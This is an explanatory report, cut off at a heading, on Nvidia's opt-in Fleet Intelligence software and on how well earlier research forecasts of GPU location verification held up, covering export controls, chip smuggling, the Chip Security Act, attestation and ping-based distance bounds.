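# Nvidia's 2025 opt-in location verification software and what researchers had forecast

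## Chip smuggling and the proposal to check where chips are

Location verification means checking where a computer chip is using evidence its holder cannot easily falsify. Since 2025, US lawmakers and researchers have promoted it as a way to catch the smuggling of artificial intelligence (AI) chips into China. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips, had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip is in. The software became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out computing power on AI chips) outside the United States.

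Several research organizations had earlier forecast how such a check would work, how long it would take to build, what it would cost and whether chipmakers would build it. Those forecasts can now be compared with an actual product.

### The chips and the controls

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but the same arithmetic suits AI models, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Data center GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, are made for this work. They have more and faster memory than gaming cards, and several usually sit together in one server. A single building may hold thousands of these servers.

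The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces US export controls, has restricted sales of the most powerful of these chips since October 2022. BIS defines them mainly by total processing performance, which is a chip's peak operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of roughly 15,800. In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold at 4,800.

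A seller needs a license to send a chip above the threshold to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), since November 2023 a seller has also needed a license to send such a chip anywhere else if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. This includes sales to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm.

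Restricted chips can be exported legally with a license, and US policy on granting licenses has loosened. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that the agency would refuse licenses for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. The presence of a restricted chip in a Chinese data center therefore does not prove a crime. The offense is diversion, which means moving an exported chip to a place or user that the export rules do not allow.

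BIS tightened the controls again on November 19, when its interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now also need a license to ship to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Before the rule, a distributor in Malaysia could generally take delivery without a license unless its owners were Chinese, which helps explain why so many smuggling routes run through the region.

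The same rule also requires data centers anywhere in the world to get a license before supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power over the internet. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the cutoff at a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

### How chips go astray

Chip designers often do not sell to the company that will use the chip. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the usual chain in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with Tavenner. The designer may sell to a server maker, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, which sells to the user. The chip can be diverted at any of these sales. Factories outside the United States make most of the AI chips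 that American companies sell abroad, which makes it harder for US officers to notice a diversion or step in.

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described a typical smuggling scheme in Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country legally buys and imports the GPUs. Smugglers then relabel them and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears. He said a shipment can range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data center.

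Public records show some of this trade. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, draws on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings. It identifies at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of larger contracts with uncredentialed suppliers. The chips cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The paper also traces 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

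The third finding in *Covert Compute* is that the ultimate owners of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, may have ties to China. This is a reason for suspicion, but not evidence that any of the hardware moved. The two documented routes total about $15 million, a tiny sum in this market. Kondi counted only chips that the records named explicitly, and considers the total almost certainly an undercount.

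Diversion can also begin near the top of the supply chain. In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a large American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). If the charge is true, vetting small foreign resellers would not have been enough to stop the diversion.

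Once a shipment has cleared, BIS has no routine source of information on where each chip is. Its investigators rely on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers (called end-use checks). These methods do catch smugglers, and Feldgoise pointed to the indictments as proof. But most of them provide information about a transaction or a buyer rather than a chip's location. An end-use check shows where particular chips are, but only on the day of the visit, and Transformer described the agency's resources as extremely constrained.

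### How many chips

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers as of early 2026. Tavenner does not say in the interview whose estimate it is, and the true number could be much higher or lower.

Researchers can count only the smuggling that someone has detected. Court documents and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, and the chips in those schemes are the minimum number smuggled. To estimate the total, researchers at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) have built statistical models that depend on an assumption about the share of smuggling nobody has found. Feldgoise gave 50% and 90% as examples of what that share might be. The true total would be twice the known cases at 50% and ten times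 the known cases at 90%, so two assumptions that are both hard to rule out give estimates that differ by a factor of five.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, treats diversion as indisputable but its exact volume as unknown. That seems right. The case for checking locations does not depend on the 450,000 figure, but any claim about how much smuggling the checks would prevent does.

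### The Chip Security Act

Location verification would give BIS the information it now lacks. Investigators would have a lead if a chip appeared outside its intended country or stopped responding. Smugglers would also have to spend money to defeat the check, which might deter some of them, though Feldgoise called the size of that effect unknowable.

The CSET researchers compared several ways to check where a chip is: inspections in person, by mail or by video; inventory software; and methods that locate the chip electronically. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged that only two met all four criteria. One was physical inspection. The other was ping-based location verification, in which a server at a known place times the chip's signed reply to limit how far away the chip can be.

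The Chip Security Act would make some form of location checking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The bill as introduced gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to bring in the first requirement, so how quickly the technology could be developed became a political question. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location verification.

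The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on March 26, 2026. Bill Huizenga's office reported a 42 to 0 vote in *UNANIMOUS*, while Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. This version requires any covered chip that leaves the United States, or moves within or between foreign countries, to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it. The requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and only with techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law.

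The Chip Security Act defines a mechanism broadly, to include software, firmware (the low-level code built into a device), hardware and physical measures. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. Commerce would choose among them, so it could carry out the act with paperwork and site visits, without requiring any chip to respond to a ping. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text requires only "periodic" audits, and that an operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips first. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection appears sound.

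The committee also relaxed the timetable, as Rehman's comparison of the two versions shows.

| Provision | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
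| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Mandatory ("shall") | At Commerce's discretion ("may"), up to two years after the assessment |

On the later timetable, stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment, if ever. Another clause would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

CBO expects that BIS would need ten more full-time employees to carry out the bill, at an average of $240,000 a year each, and that the bill would cost the agency $12 million through 2031. That figure does not include what chipmakers would spend to build a mechanism.

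The Chip Security Act's best route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another, as Cooper and Burke noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). On November 13, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, described the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's version. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, opposes the Chip Security Act. On November 18, Rehman wrote that negotiations were continuing and that the final text was due in December.

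At that point, the Chip Security Act was not law, and Congress had not settled whether to include it in the defense bill. Its deadlines all count from enactment, so none had started to run. If Congress enacts the committee's text in December 2026, the first requirement will be due in December 2027.

### The forecasters and how to judge them

Five organizations supplied the estimates. IAPS is a think tank that works on AI policy, including the governance of computing hardware. CNAS is a Washington think tank that specializes in national security and defense. RAND is a large nonprofit research organization that has long worked for the US government. The Institute for Progress is a Washington think tank that works on science, technology and innovation policy. CSET, part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, studies the security implications of emerging technologies.

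CSET's main report came out four months after Fleet Intelligence became generally available, so it cannot count as a forecast of that release. Its estimates are also for a different system, a centralized one that a BIS-certified third party would run. They are useful as a later and more detailed check on the earlier figures.

The estimates also involve different kinds of claims, so a fact that confirms one may be irrelevant to another. For example, a working system confirms that a location check is feasible, as long as it does what the researcher described and resists the kind of cheating the researcher had in mind. A demonstration on a few chips is weaker support than a product that customers run every day. A company's refusal to build such a system is not evidence against feasibility.

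Estimates of how long a system will take to build, or how much it will cost, are usually conditional on a chipmaker building it. They can be tested only if someone does build it and the schedule or spending becomes public. If a researcher estimated the cost of a worldwide network of timing servers and Nvidia then released something simpler, the simpler product's low cost would not prove the researcher wrong, because the estimate was for a system nobody had built.

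Predictions of conduct are about what a company will do, with or without a law to compel it. They should be judged by the company's actions, not the quality of its engineering. A researcher may correctly predict that a location check will be easy to build but be wrong that the firm will offer it. Motives are harder to determine than actions, because a firm that acts while Congress is debating a mandate may be responding to the mandate, to its customers or to both.

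Each forecast gets one of four verdicts, based on the evidence up to early December 2026. A forecast held if events matched it as stated, and failed if they contradicted it. It partly held if a separable part came true, or if the outcome was weaker than the forecaster described. For example, a forecast that a chipmaker would verify the location of all its exports would partly hold if the company did so only for willing customers. A forecast is untested if its condition never came about or if the facts needed to judge it are not public.

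## How Nvidia's software works and what it reuses

Nvidia's software became public in December 2025 through a Reuters report and a company blog post. Reuters described it as a way to find chips, while Nvidia's post described it as a way to keep them running efficiently and never mentioned verifying a location. Five months later, Nvidia released the product with public documentation and source code, so outsiders can now check both descriptions.

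### The December 2025 accounts

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had demonstrated the technology privately in recent months but had not released it. It would be an optional software update for customers. People familiar with the matter said it would use the confidential computing features of Nvidia's GPUs.

Confidential computing uses hardware features to isolate a computation and let the device prove that it is genuine. It mainly helps customers who rent machines they do not control. For example, a hospital that sends patient records to a rented GPU can check that the GPU is genuine, then keep the records hidden from the company that runs the data center. A location check needs only the proof that the device is genuine.

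An unnamed Nvidia official said the company had built the software so that customers could track their chips' computing performance. The official said the software would also use the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate roughly where a chip is. A reply that arrives quickly cannot have come from far away.

The official compared the expected result to what other internet-based services can provide, which is a modest standard. A website that guesses a visitor's country usually looks up the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the think tank IAPS, classed such lookups among methods that technically advanced opponents can easily defeat. But the official may have been comparing only precision, and a timing check can be as imprecise as an IP lookup while being harder to fool.

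Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on Blackwell, its flagship chip generation at the time. The official said Blackwell has more security features for attestation than the two older generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Ampere (which includes the A100). Attestation is a signed statement that a device uses to prove its identity and the state of its software to a remote party. Nvidia was still examining options for the older chips.

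Nvidia's on-the-record statement to Reuters was narrower than the official's account. The company said it was setting up a service to monitor the "health and inventory" of a customer's GPUs, and did not mention their location.

Nvidia took the same position in its own post, *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*. The company was developing a service that customers would install themselves to watch for power spikes, overheating, idle chips, inconsistent settings and failing parts. A dashboard would show a customer's GPUs worldwide or by "compute zone", which Nvidia defined as a group of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. Nvidia also denied in the post that its GPUs have hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

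The denial is consistent with the Reuters report. Hardware tracking would involve a component inside the chip that reports its position whether or not the owner agrees, whereas Nvidia's software is a program that the owner chooses to install and that lets a server estimate the chip's position from network delays. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to distinguish the two. Reuters noted that China's top cybersecurity regulator had called the company in for questioning about possible backdoors, after the calls in Washington for location verification.

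According to Nvidia's documentation, the customer supplies the zones that the dashboard uses to sort machines. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* had inferred from Nvidia's earlier post that the software must be able to detect where machines are, because the dashboard can sort them into zones that represent physical places. The documentation does not support that inference.

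### From the server to the dashboard

Nvidia called the service GPU Health before releasing it as Fleet Intelligence. Its two main parts are a small program, called an agent, that runs in the background on each of the customer's servers, and a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

To set up the software, a customer's administrator logs in to NGC, Nvidia's cloud portal, and creates an enrollment token, a secret string that ties a machine to the customer's account. The administrator then installs the agent on a GPU server and runs a command that includes the token. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the machine should appear on the customer's dashboard one to five minutes after the agent starts.

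The agent gets most of its information from software that data centers already use. The GPU's driver passes readings to Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), an existing monitoring tool, and the agent reads them from there. It collects other facts, such as memory and disk use, from the server's operating system. According to Nvidia's *Architecture* page, the agent finds the components it can monitor, collects readings, checks whether each component is healthy and then publishes the results. The agent uses less than 100 megabytes of memory and 1% of the processor's time, according to its public code page, Nvidia (2026).

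Most of these readings are telemetry, meaning measurements that a machine sends out about itself. They include temperature, power draw, clock speed, memory errors and the share of time that each part of the GPU is busy. The agent also sends a description of the machine itself, and that is where any clues to location would be. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists dozens of items, each with a reason for collecting it. Four of them bear on where a chip is or which chip it is:

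- The serial number of each GPU, which Nvidia says it collects for warranty, returns and inventory.
- A separate unique identifier for each GPU.
- The server's public IP address, which Nvidia says it uses for auditing and for tracing access from outside.
- The time the machine last started. Nvidia's example includes the local clock's offset from universal time, which hints at a time zone.

With a serial number and a public IP address, Nvidia could roughly check a chip's location without timing anything. It could look up the country where the address is registered and compare that with the country it shipped the chip to. This would catch a careless smuggler, but a smuggler could evade it by sending the traffic through a server in another country, so that Nvidia would see that server's address instead.

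The agent can send its results to Nvidia's cloud service, which analyzes errors using the machine's history and recommends repairs. Customers can view the results on the dashboard, receive alerts by email or Slack, and download reports on their inventory and its errors.

Compute zones are labels that customers supply, not locations that the software measures. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* told customers to create the zones and assign machines to them, and gave data centers, states and countries as examples. As of version 1.4.2 of the service, customers can no longer assign the zone on the website. The agent passes it to Nvidia instead, and the Inventory guide tells the administrator to give the agent the zone when enrolling the machine. If the administrator leaves it out, the dashboard shows "Unassigned".

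An administrator in Shanghai could therefore enroll a server in a zone named "Singapore". The label would help an honest customer organize its machines, but it only records where the customer says they are.

### How a GPU proves what it is

The readings described so far come from software on a server that the customer controls, but the GPU itself signs the attestation evidence.

A digital signature relies on a pair of mathematically linked numbers called keys. The private key stays inside the chip's security hardware, which should prevent software on the server from reading it. The public key can be given to anyone. The GPU uses its private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches. Producing a valid signature without the private key is practically impossible. If someone changes even one character of the message, the signature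 no longer matches.

The checker also has to confirm that the public key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU and not to a program imitating one. It does this with a certificate, which links the key to the device and carries a signature that traces back to a key controlled by Nvidia, known as the root of trust. Anyone who trusts that root key can check the identity of any chip whose certificate leads back to it.

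A valid signature does not show when the GPU made it. A cheat could record a signed message in January, move the chip in February and resend the message in March. The standard protection is challenge and response. The checker sends a random number that it has never used before, and the device has to include that number in what it signs. The January recording would contain the wrong number, so the checker would reject it. The checker must pick the number, because a cheat who could choose it could prepare the answer in advance.

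IAPS proposed a location check based on challenge and response. A landmark server (a server at a known place) sends the challenge and times the chip's reply. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that it replied after the challenge was sent. The response time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Fleet Intelligence uses attestation for a different purpose, which is to check that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. Nvidia described the steps in its release post, *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*:

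1. The agent asks the GPU for "measurements" while it is running. These are short fingerprints computed from its firmware and settings, and they change if the firmware changes.
2. The GPU signs the measurements, using its device certificate.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements over a secure channel to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service.
4. That service compares them with a reference manifest, a list of expected values that Nvidia generates whenever it builds a version of the GPU's startup firmware.
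5. The service returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, which shows the result on the customer's dashboard.

The check runs once a day or whenever the customer asks for it. Nvidia's post does not cover the random challenge or who chooses it.

A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running firmware that Nvidia recognizes, but not where the GPU is. A smuggled Blackwell chip with its original firmware should pass in Shenzhen as it would in Texas, as long as it can reach Nvidia's service.

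A location check still needs attestation to tie a reply to one particular chip. Without it, a smuggler could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a rack of GPUs in China. A signature prevents this unless someone extracts the chip's private key.

Reuters' sources correctly said Nvidia would draw on confidential computing, but Fleet Intelligence uses only part of it. Nvidia's installation instructions for the agent limit attestation to systems that are not in confidential computing mode. Attestation verifies the GPU's identity and the state of its firmware, while the features that isolate a customer's computation stay off. This makes the check easier to adopt, because operators do not have to change how their GPUs run normal work.

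### Who can see, change or withhold the data

Customers control whether the agent sends any data to Nvidia. It can send results to Nvidia's cloud, write them to local files, or make them available to the customer's own monitoring tools. Customers can also revoke the tokens used to enroll machines and set how long the service keeps their data, which is 365 days by default.

Nvidia receives whatever the customer sends. The company also plans to collect anonymous fault data from all its customers' machines to train software that predicts failures. Cloud companies and their tenants can both use the service, with separate alert rules for each. Nvidia's documentation describes no data feed to BIS or any other government agency, so a customer or Nvidia would have to pass the information on.

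Neither the agent nor the cloud service can turn a GPU off. The agent only reads data and does not change the server's settings. Tom's Hardware noted that if Nvidia learned through the service that some of its GPUs were in China illegally, it could not use the software to disable them. It could probably use the data to investigate how they got there.

Nvidia made the agent's source code public so that customers can see exactly what it collects, which is a sensible answer to worries about backdoors. But the Apache license also allows anyone to modify the code, so an operator could build a version that reports a false zone, serial number or IP address. Nvidia's servers would still see the real address of the incoming connection, though that might belong to a relay. Of the data the agent sends, Nvidia describes only the attestation measurements as signed by the GPU.

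A customer can also stop reporting to the service. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that version 1.8 added a chart of the percentage of machines online over the previous ten days. Version 1.7 added an option to remove machines automatically once they have been offline for a set period. The option is off by default, the service records every removal, and removed machines still appear in inventory reports. A compliance officer could use these records to ask why 200 servers went offline in one week. The service treats offline machines as a maintenance problem, because servers go offline for many ordinary reasons.

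Version 1.5 added signed inventory reports, which may matter more for export controls. A customer can request a report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature. A cloud company could give this to a supplier, lender or government inspector, who could confirm that Nvidia's service produced it and that nobody has edited it since. But if the customer entered a false zone, the report would include it and still carry a valid signature.

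### The May 2026 release

Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) covered the general release on May 13. The service is free for owners and operators of Nvidia's data center GPUs and for tenants who rent them. The AI cloud companies Lambda and IREN had tested it before the release.

Nvidia promoted the software as a tool for running data centers. Lambda's chief scientific officer, Chuan Li, praised its early warnings of failures and its reports on the health of the company's GPUs. Neither Li nor Nvidia mentioned smuggling in the release post. Nvidia publicly linked the software to smuggling when it announced its November 30 requirement for foreign neoclouds and, as Martin reported, described the software as a way to combat diversion.

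At release, the service supported the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips, but attestation worked only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Version 1.4 added monitoring for two older generations, which the service had previously rejected.

| Generation | Example | Monitoring | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Added in version 1.4 | No |
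| Ada Lovelace | L40S | Added in version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | H100 | From general release | No |
| Blackwell | B200 | From general release | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPUs | From general release | Yes |

The difference between monitoring and attestation is important for catching smugglers. If a server reports that it contains an H100 with a certain serial number, Fleet Intelligence has no other evidence that the report is true. The operator could have copied the serial number of a chip legally installed elsewhere. Reported serial numbers can also be wrong by accident. Version 1.3 fixed a bug that had reported duplicate serial numbers for GB200 systems, which use Blackwell chips.

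The chips without attestation still matter for export controls. The H100 far exceeds BIS's main threshold of 4,800, and even the A100, which dates from 2020, is just above it, with a score of 4,992.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that President Trump would allow exports to China of the H200, a more recent Hopper chip. To tell a legally exported H200 in China from a smuggled one, investigators would need to know which individual chip it is, but Fleet Intelligence has no signed evidence of a Hopper chip's identity.

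### Whether the released software times replies

The most important part of the Reuters report was the timing check, and Nvidia has not documented one in the released product.

The release post divides the service into inventory, health reports and integrity. It mentions location only in the grouping of machines into zones. The list of data the agent collects includes neither a measured location nor round-trip time, the time from sending a message to a device to receiving its reply. The architecture page describes no step in which the agent answers a timed challenge. Version 1.2.1 of the agent, published on April 28, 2026, has packages for attestation, enrollment, data export and similar jobs, but none named for timing or location.

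This evidence has gaps. Nvidia built the agent on GPUd, an open-source monitoring program, and the package list covers only the code Nvidia added. A component inherited from GPUd could therefore measure network delays without appearing in the list. The data list covers only the agent that runs inside a server's main operating system, not the second, "out-of-band" collector mentioned in the release notes. Collectors of this type typically work through a small management computer built into the server.

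Nvidia could time replies without any special code in the agent, because a server can estimate round-trip time from the first few messages of an ordinary internet connection. The official who spoke to Reuters described a delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, which is consistent with Nvidia taking the measurement entirely on its own servers. Nvidia does not publish the code that runs on them. This method would reveal the distance to whatever machine was holding the connection, which might not be the server containing the GPU.

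The release notes contain a few hints that the service handles location. Version 1.2 changed how the dashboard loads a map. Version 1.9 renamed the data field "geoLocation" to "location" and "computeZoneGeoLocation" to "computeZoneLocation". The notes do not cover how the service fills in either field. It could use the customer's label, an IP lookup, a timing measurement or some combination.

Version 1.5 added measurements of latency, or delay, for the information that agents send to the service. Nvidia says the measurements are for monitoring performance and troubleshooting the flow of data. Delays of this kind can include the time that Nvidia's own systems take to process a message, which would make them a poor guide to distance.

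The clearest claim that the product uses timing comes from a short news item, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, published on December 1, 2026. It reports that Fleet Intelligence uses telemetry and communications latency to assess whether chips are at authorized locations. This agrees with what the Nvidia official told Reuters a year earlier, but none of Nvidia's technical documents confirm it.

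Nvidia plausibly measures delays on its own servers and uses them as one clue among several. The product seems much less likely to include the stronger check that researchers proposed, in which the GPU signs a fresh challenge while a landmark server times the reply. The agent would have to carry that challenge to the GPU, and Nvidia's documentation doesn't mention this, though it is detailed enough to cover disk models and memory temperatures. The only signed exchange it describes runs about once a day and produces a pass or a fail.

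### The forecast that existing chips would be enough

In 2024, IAPS wrote that a timing-based location check would require each chip to have its own secret key and a way to answer challenges. It judged that AI chips from Nvidia and AMD already contained security modules that could "likely be used" for this after a firmware update. It pointed to a small processor inside Nvidia's GPUs that can perform cryptographic operations, and to the H100's trusted execution environment, the protected area that makes confidential computing possible.

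If this was correct, governments would not have to wait years for chipmakers to design new hardware and bring it to market. New hardware also would not affect the chips already sold.

Nvidia added no new hardware for Fleet Intelligence and built most of the software from existing parts. The device certificates, remote attestation service and reference manifests came from its work on confidential computing. DCGM and GPUd already collected health data. Nvidia also drew on its experience of running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud. The new work was largely an agent to connect these parts and a service to display the results.

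The product meets some of IAPS's requirements and, as far as its documentation shows, lacks others.

| What IAPS said a location check needs | What Nvidia has documented in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|
| A secret key in each chip | Device keys, used for attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Software that communicates with landmark servers | An agent that communicates with Nvidia's cloud service |
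| A reliable clock, on the chip or at the landmark | No timing of replies |
| A secure network of landmark servers around the world | No landmark servers |

The product Nvidia released also did not need the firmware update that IAPS expected. Blackwell chips could already sign measurements on request, so Nvidia could deliver the rest as ordinary software on the server. Speed hardly matters for an integrity check that runs once a day, but a real timing check might still require new firmware. The GPU would have to answer quickly and consistently, because any time it spends preparing its signature makes it look farther away.

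Intel's (2026) documentation for its own attestation service lists the H100 and B200 as GPUs that can prove their identity remotely when used for confidential computing. So IAPS was right that the H100 has hardware capable of producing signed proof, but Fleet Intelligence does not use it. The Nvidia official told Reuters in 2025 that the company was examining options for older chips, but the release notes through version 1.9 do not list attestation for Hopper as an addition.

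Nvidia has not explained why. One possible reason is that the H100 attestation Intel documents is for confidential computing, whereas Fleet Intelligence attests GPUs that are not in that mode. If Hopper chips can produce suitable evidence only with confidential computing turned on, Nvidia would have to change the chips' firmware or ask customers to turn that mode on. The official's remark that Blackwell has more security features for attestation fits this explanation but does not prove it.

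The forecast was partly right, because existing security hardware was enough to give Nvidia's newer chips a verifiable identity without a redesign. IAPS's more specific claim, that the H100 could support a location check after a firmware update, is untested because nobody has publicly released such an update. Nvidia left out the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so it has not done this work. The omission may mean the work is harder than IAPS thought, but it does not show that the work is impossible. The same is true of AMD's chips, which Fleet Intelligence does not cover.

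## How signal travel time limits where a chip can be

The location check researchers proposed works because no message can travel faster than light. If a chip answers a server within a few thousandths of a second, it cannot be on another continent. IAPS adapted this idea to AI chips in its 2024 report, after comparing it with more familiar ways to locate a device.

### Why researchers chose timing

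IAPS sorted the electronic methods into three groups. In the first, a device works out its own position, usually from GPS satellites, and reports it. GPS is normally precise to within 3 to 100 meters, but its civilian signals are unencrypted and easy to imitate. One research team imitated them with about $200 of equipment. GPS receivers also need a clear path to the satellites, which a chip in a metal rack inside a data center rarely has.

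The second group matches a device's network surroundings, such as its IP address or nearby wifi routers, to known places. One researcher fooled such a system for less than $120.

The first two groups of methods rely on information that the chip's holder can rewrite. The third relies on travel time, which is harder to fake because relaying a message makes it take longer to arrive. IAPS preferred timing for this reason, although it is the least precise of the three. It expected errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method of calculation and the number of servers. That is too imprecise to locate a building but often good enough to tell one country from another.

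Feldgoise told Tavenner that every method CSET compared, except timing and physical inspection, fell short on security, and that some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. CSET then compared those two in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. In every scenario, timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspection did.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rated a similar list for IAPS in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* and reached a slightly different result.

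| Method | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Access needed (Avellar and Grunewald) | Met all four CSET criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | No |
| Sending chips in for inspection | High | Relatively invasive | No |
| Timed replies | High | Not invasive | Yes |

The disagreement is about sending chips in for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which leaves little time to fetch them from another country. They acknowledge that an owner could send a replica, or a different chip with the right serial number attached. This is a security problem, as CSET's criteria would suggest, but embassy staff could largely solve it by switching the chip on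 and having it produce signed proof of its identity. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that step for on-site inspections.

Fakes are a problem for on-site inspectors too. According to the Super Micro indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald recount it, the defendants set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace equipment they had already shipped to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A timed check would probably have exposed this scheme, because a dummy cannot sign a reply and the real chips would have responded slowly from China or not at all. But a timed check cannot locate chips that are switched off, such as those in transit or in a warehouse.

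### From travel time to distance

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. In the glass of a fiber-optic cable, which carries most long-distance internet traffic, it covers about two-thirds of that, or 200 km. IAPS used this speed to set an upper limit on distance:

*D* = 200 × *T*

*T* is the time in milliseconds that a message takes to travel one way between the chip and a landmark server, and *D* is the greatest possible distance between them in kilometers. A message that took 5 milliseconds over fiber cannot have come from more than 1,000 km away.

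The landmark times the whole exchange, so the verifier does not have to trust the chip's clock. The landmark sends a challenge, waits for the signed reply and divides the round-trip time by two. Messages often take different routes out and back, so half the round-trip time may not be the true one-way time. The limit is still valid because each leg is at least as long as the straight line between the two machines. In a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the two legs together cover at most 2,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the landmark.

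Anything that slows the reply makes the limit larger. Each extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km, whether the cause is congestion or the time the chip takes to prepare its signature. Indirect routes can add far more. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels about 11,050 km instead of 7,500 because it goes through Stockholm, Munich and then Stockholm again.

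A fast reply can rule out most of the world as a chip's location, but some replies are too slow to rule out anywhere. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, about the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. The one-way time of 178 milliseconds gives a distance limit of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply this slow would not rule out any location.

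An unsigned follow-up to the 2024 report, also from IAPS, describes how a full check would run:

1. The chip's owner sets the data center's firewall to let the landmarks' messages through.
2. The chip proves its identity to one landmark, which gives the chip's address to others near the place where it is supposed to be. Most GPUs cannot run this exchange alone, so the server's main processor passes along messages that the GPU has signed.
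3. Each landmark pings the chip about 20 times and keeps the shortest time. Delays can only lengthen a reply, so the fastest one gives the tightest limit.
4. Each landmark converts its time into a distance, which is the radius of a circle on the map. The chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.
5. The system repeats the check over hours or days before anyone treats a bad result as suspicious.

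### A chip in Tokyo and a chip in Shanghai

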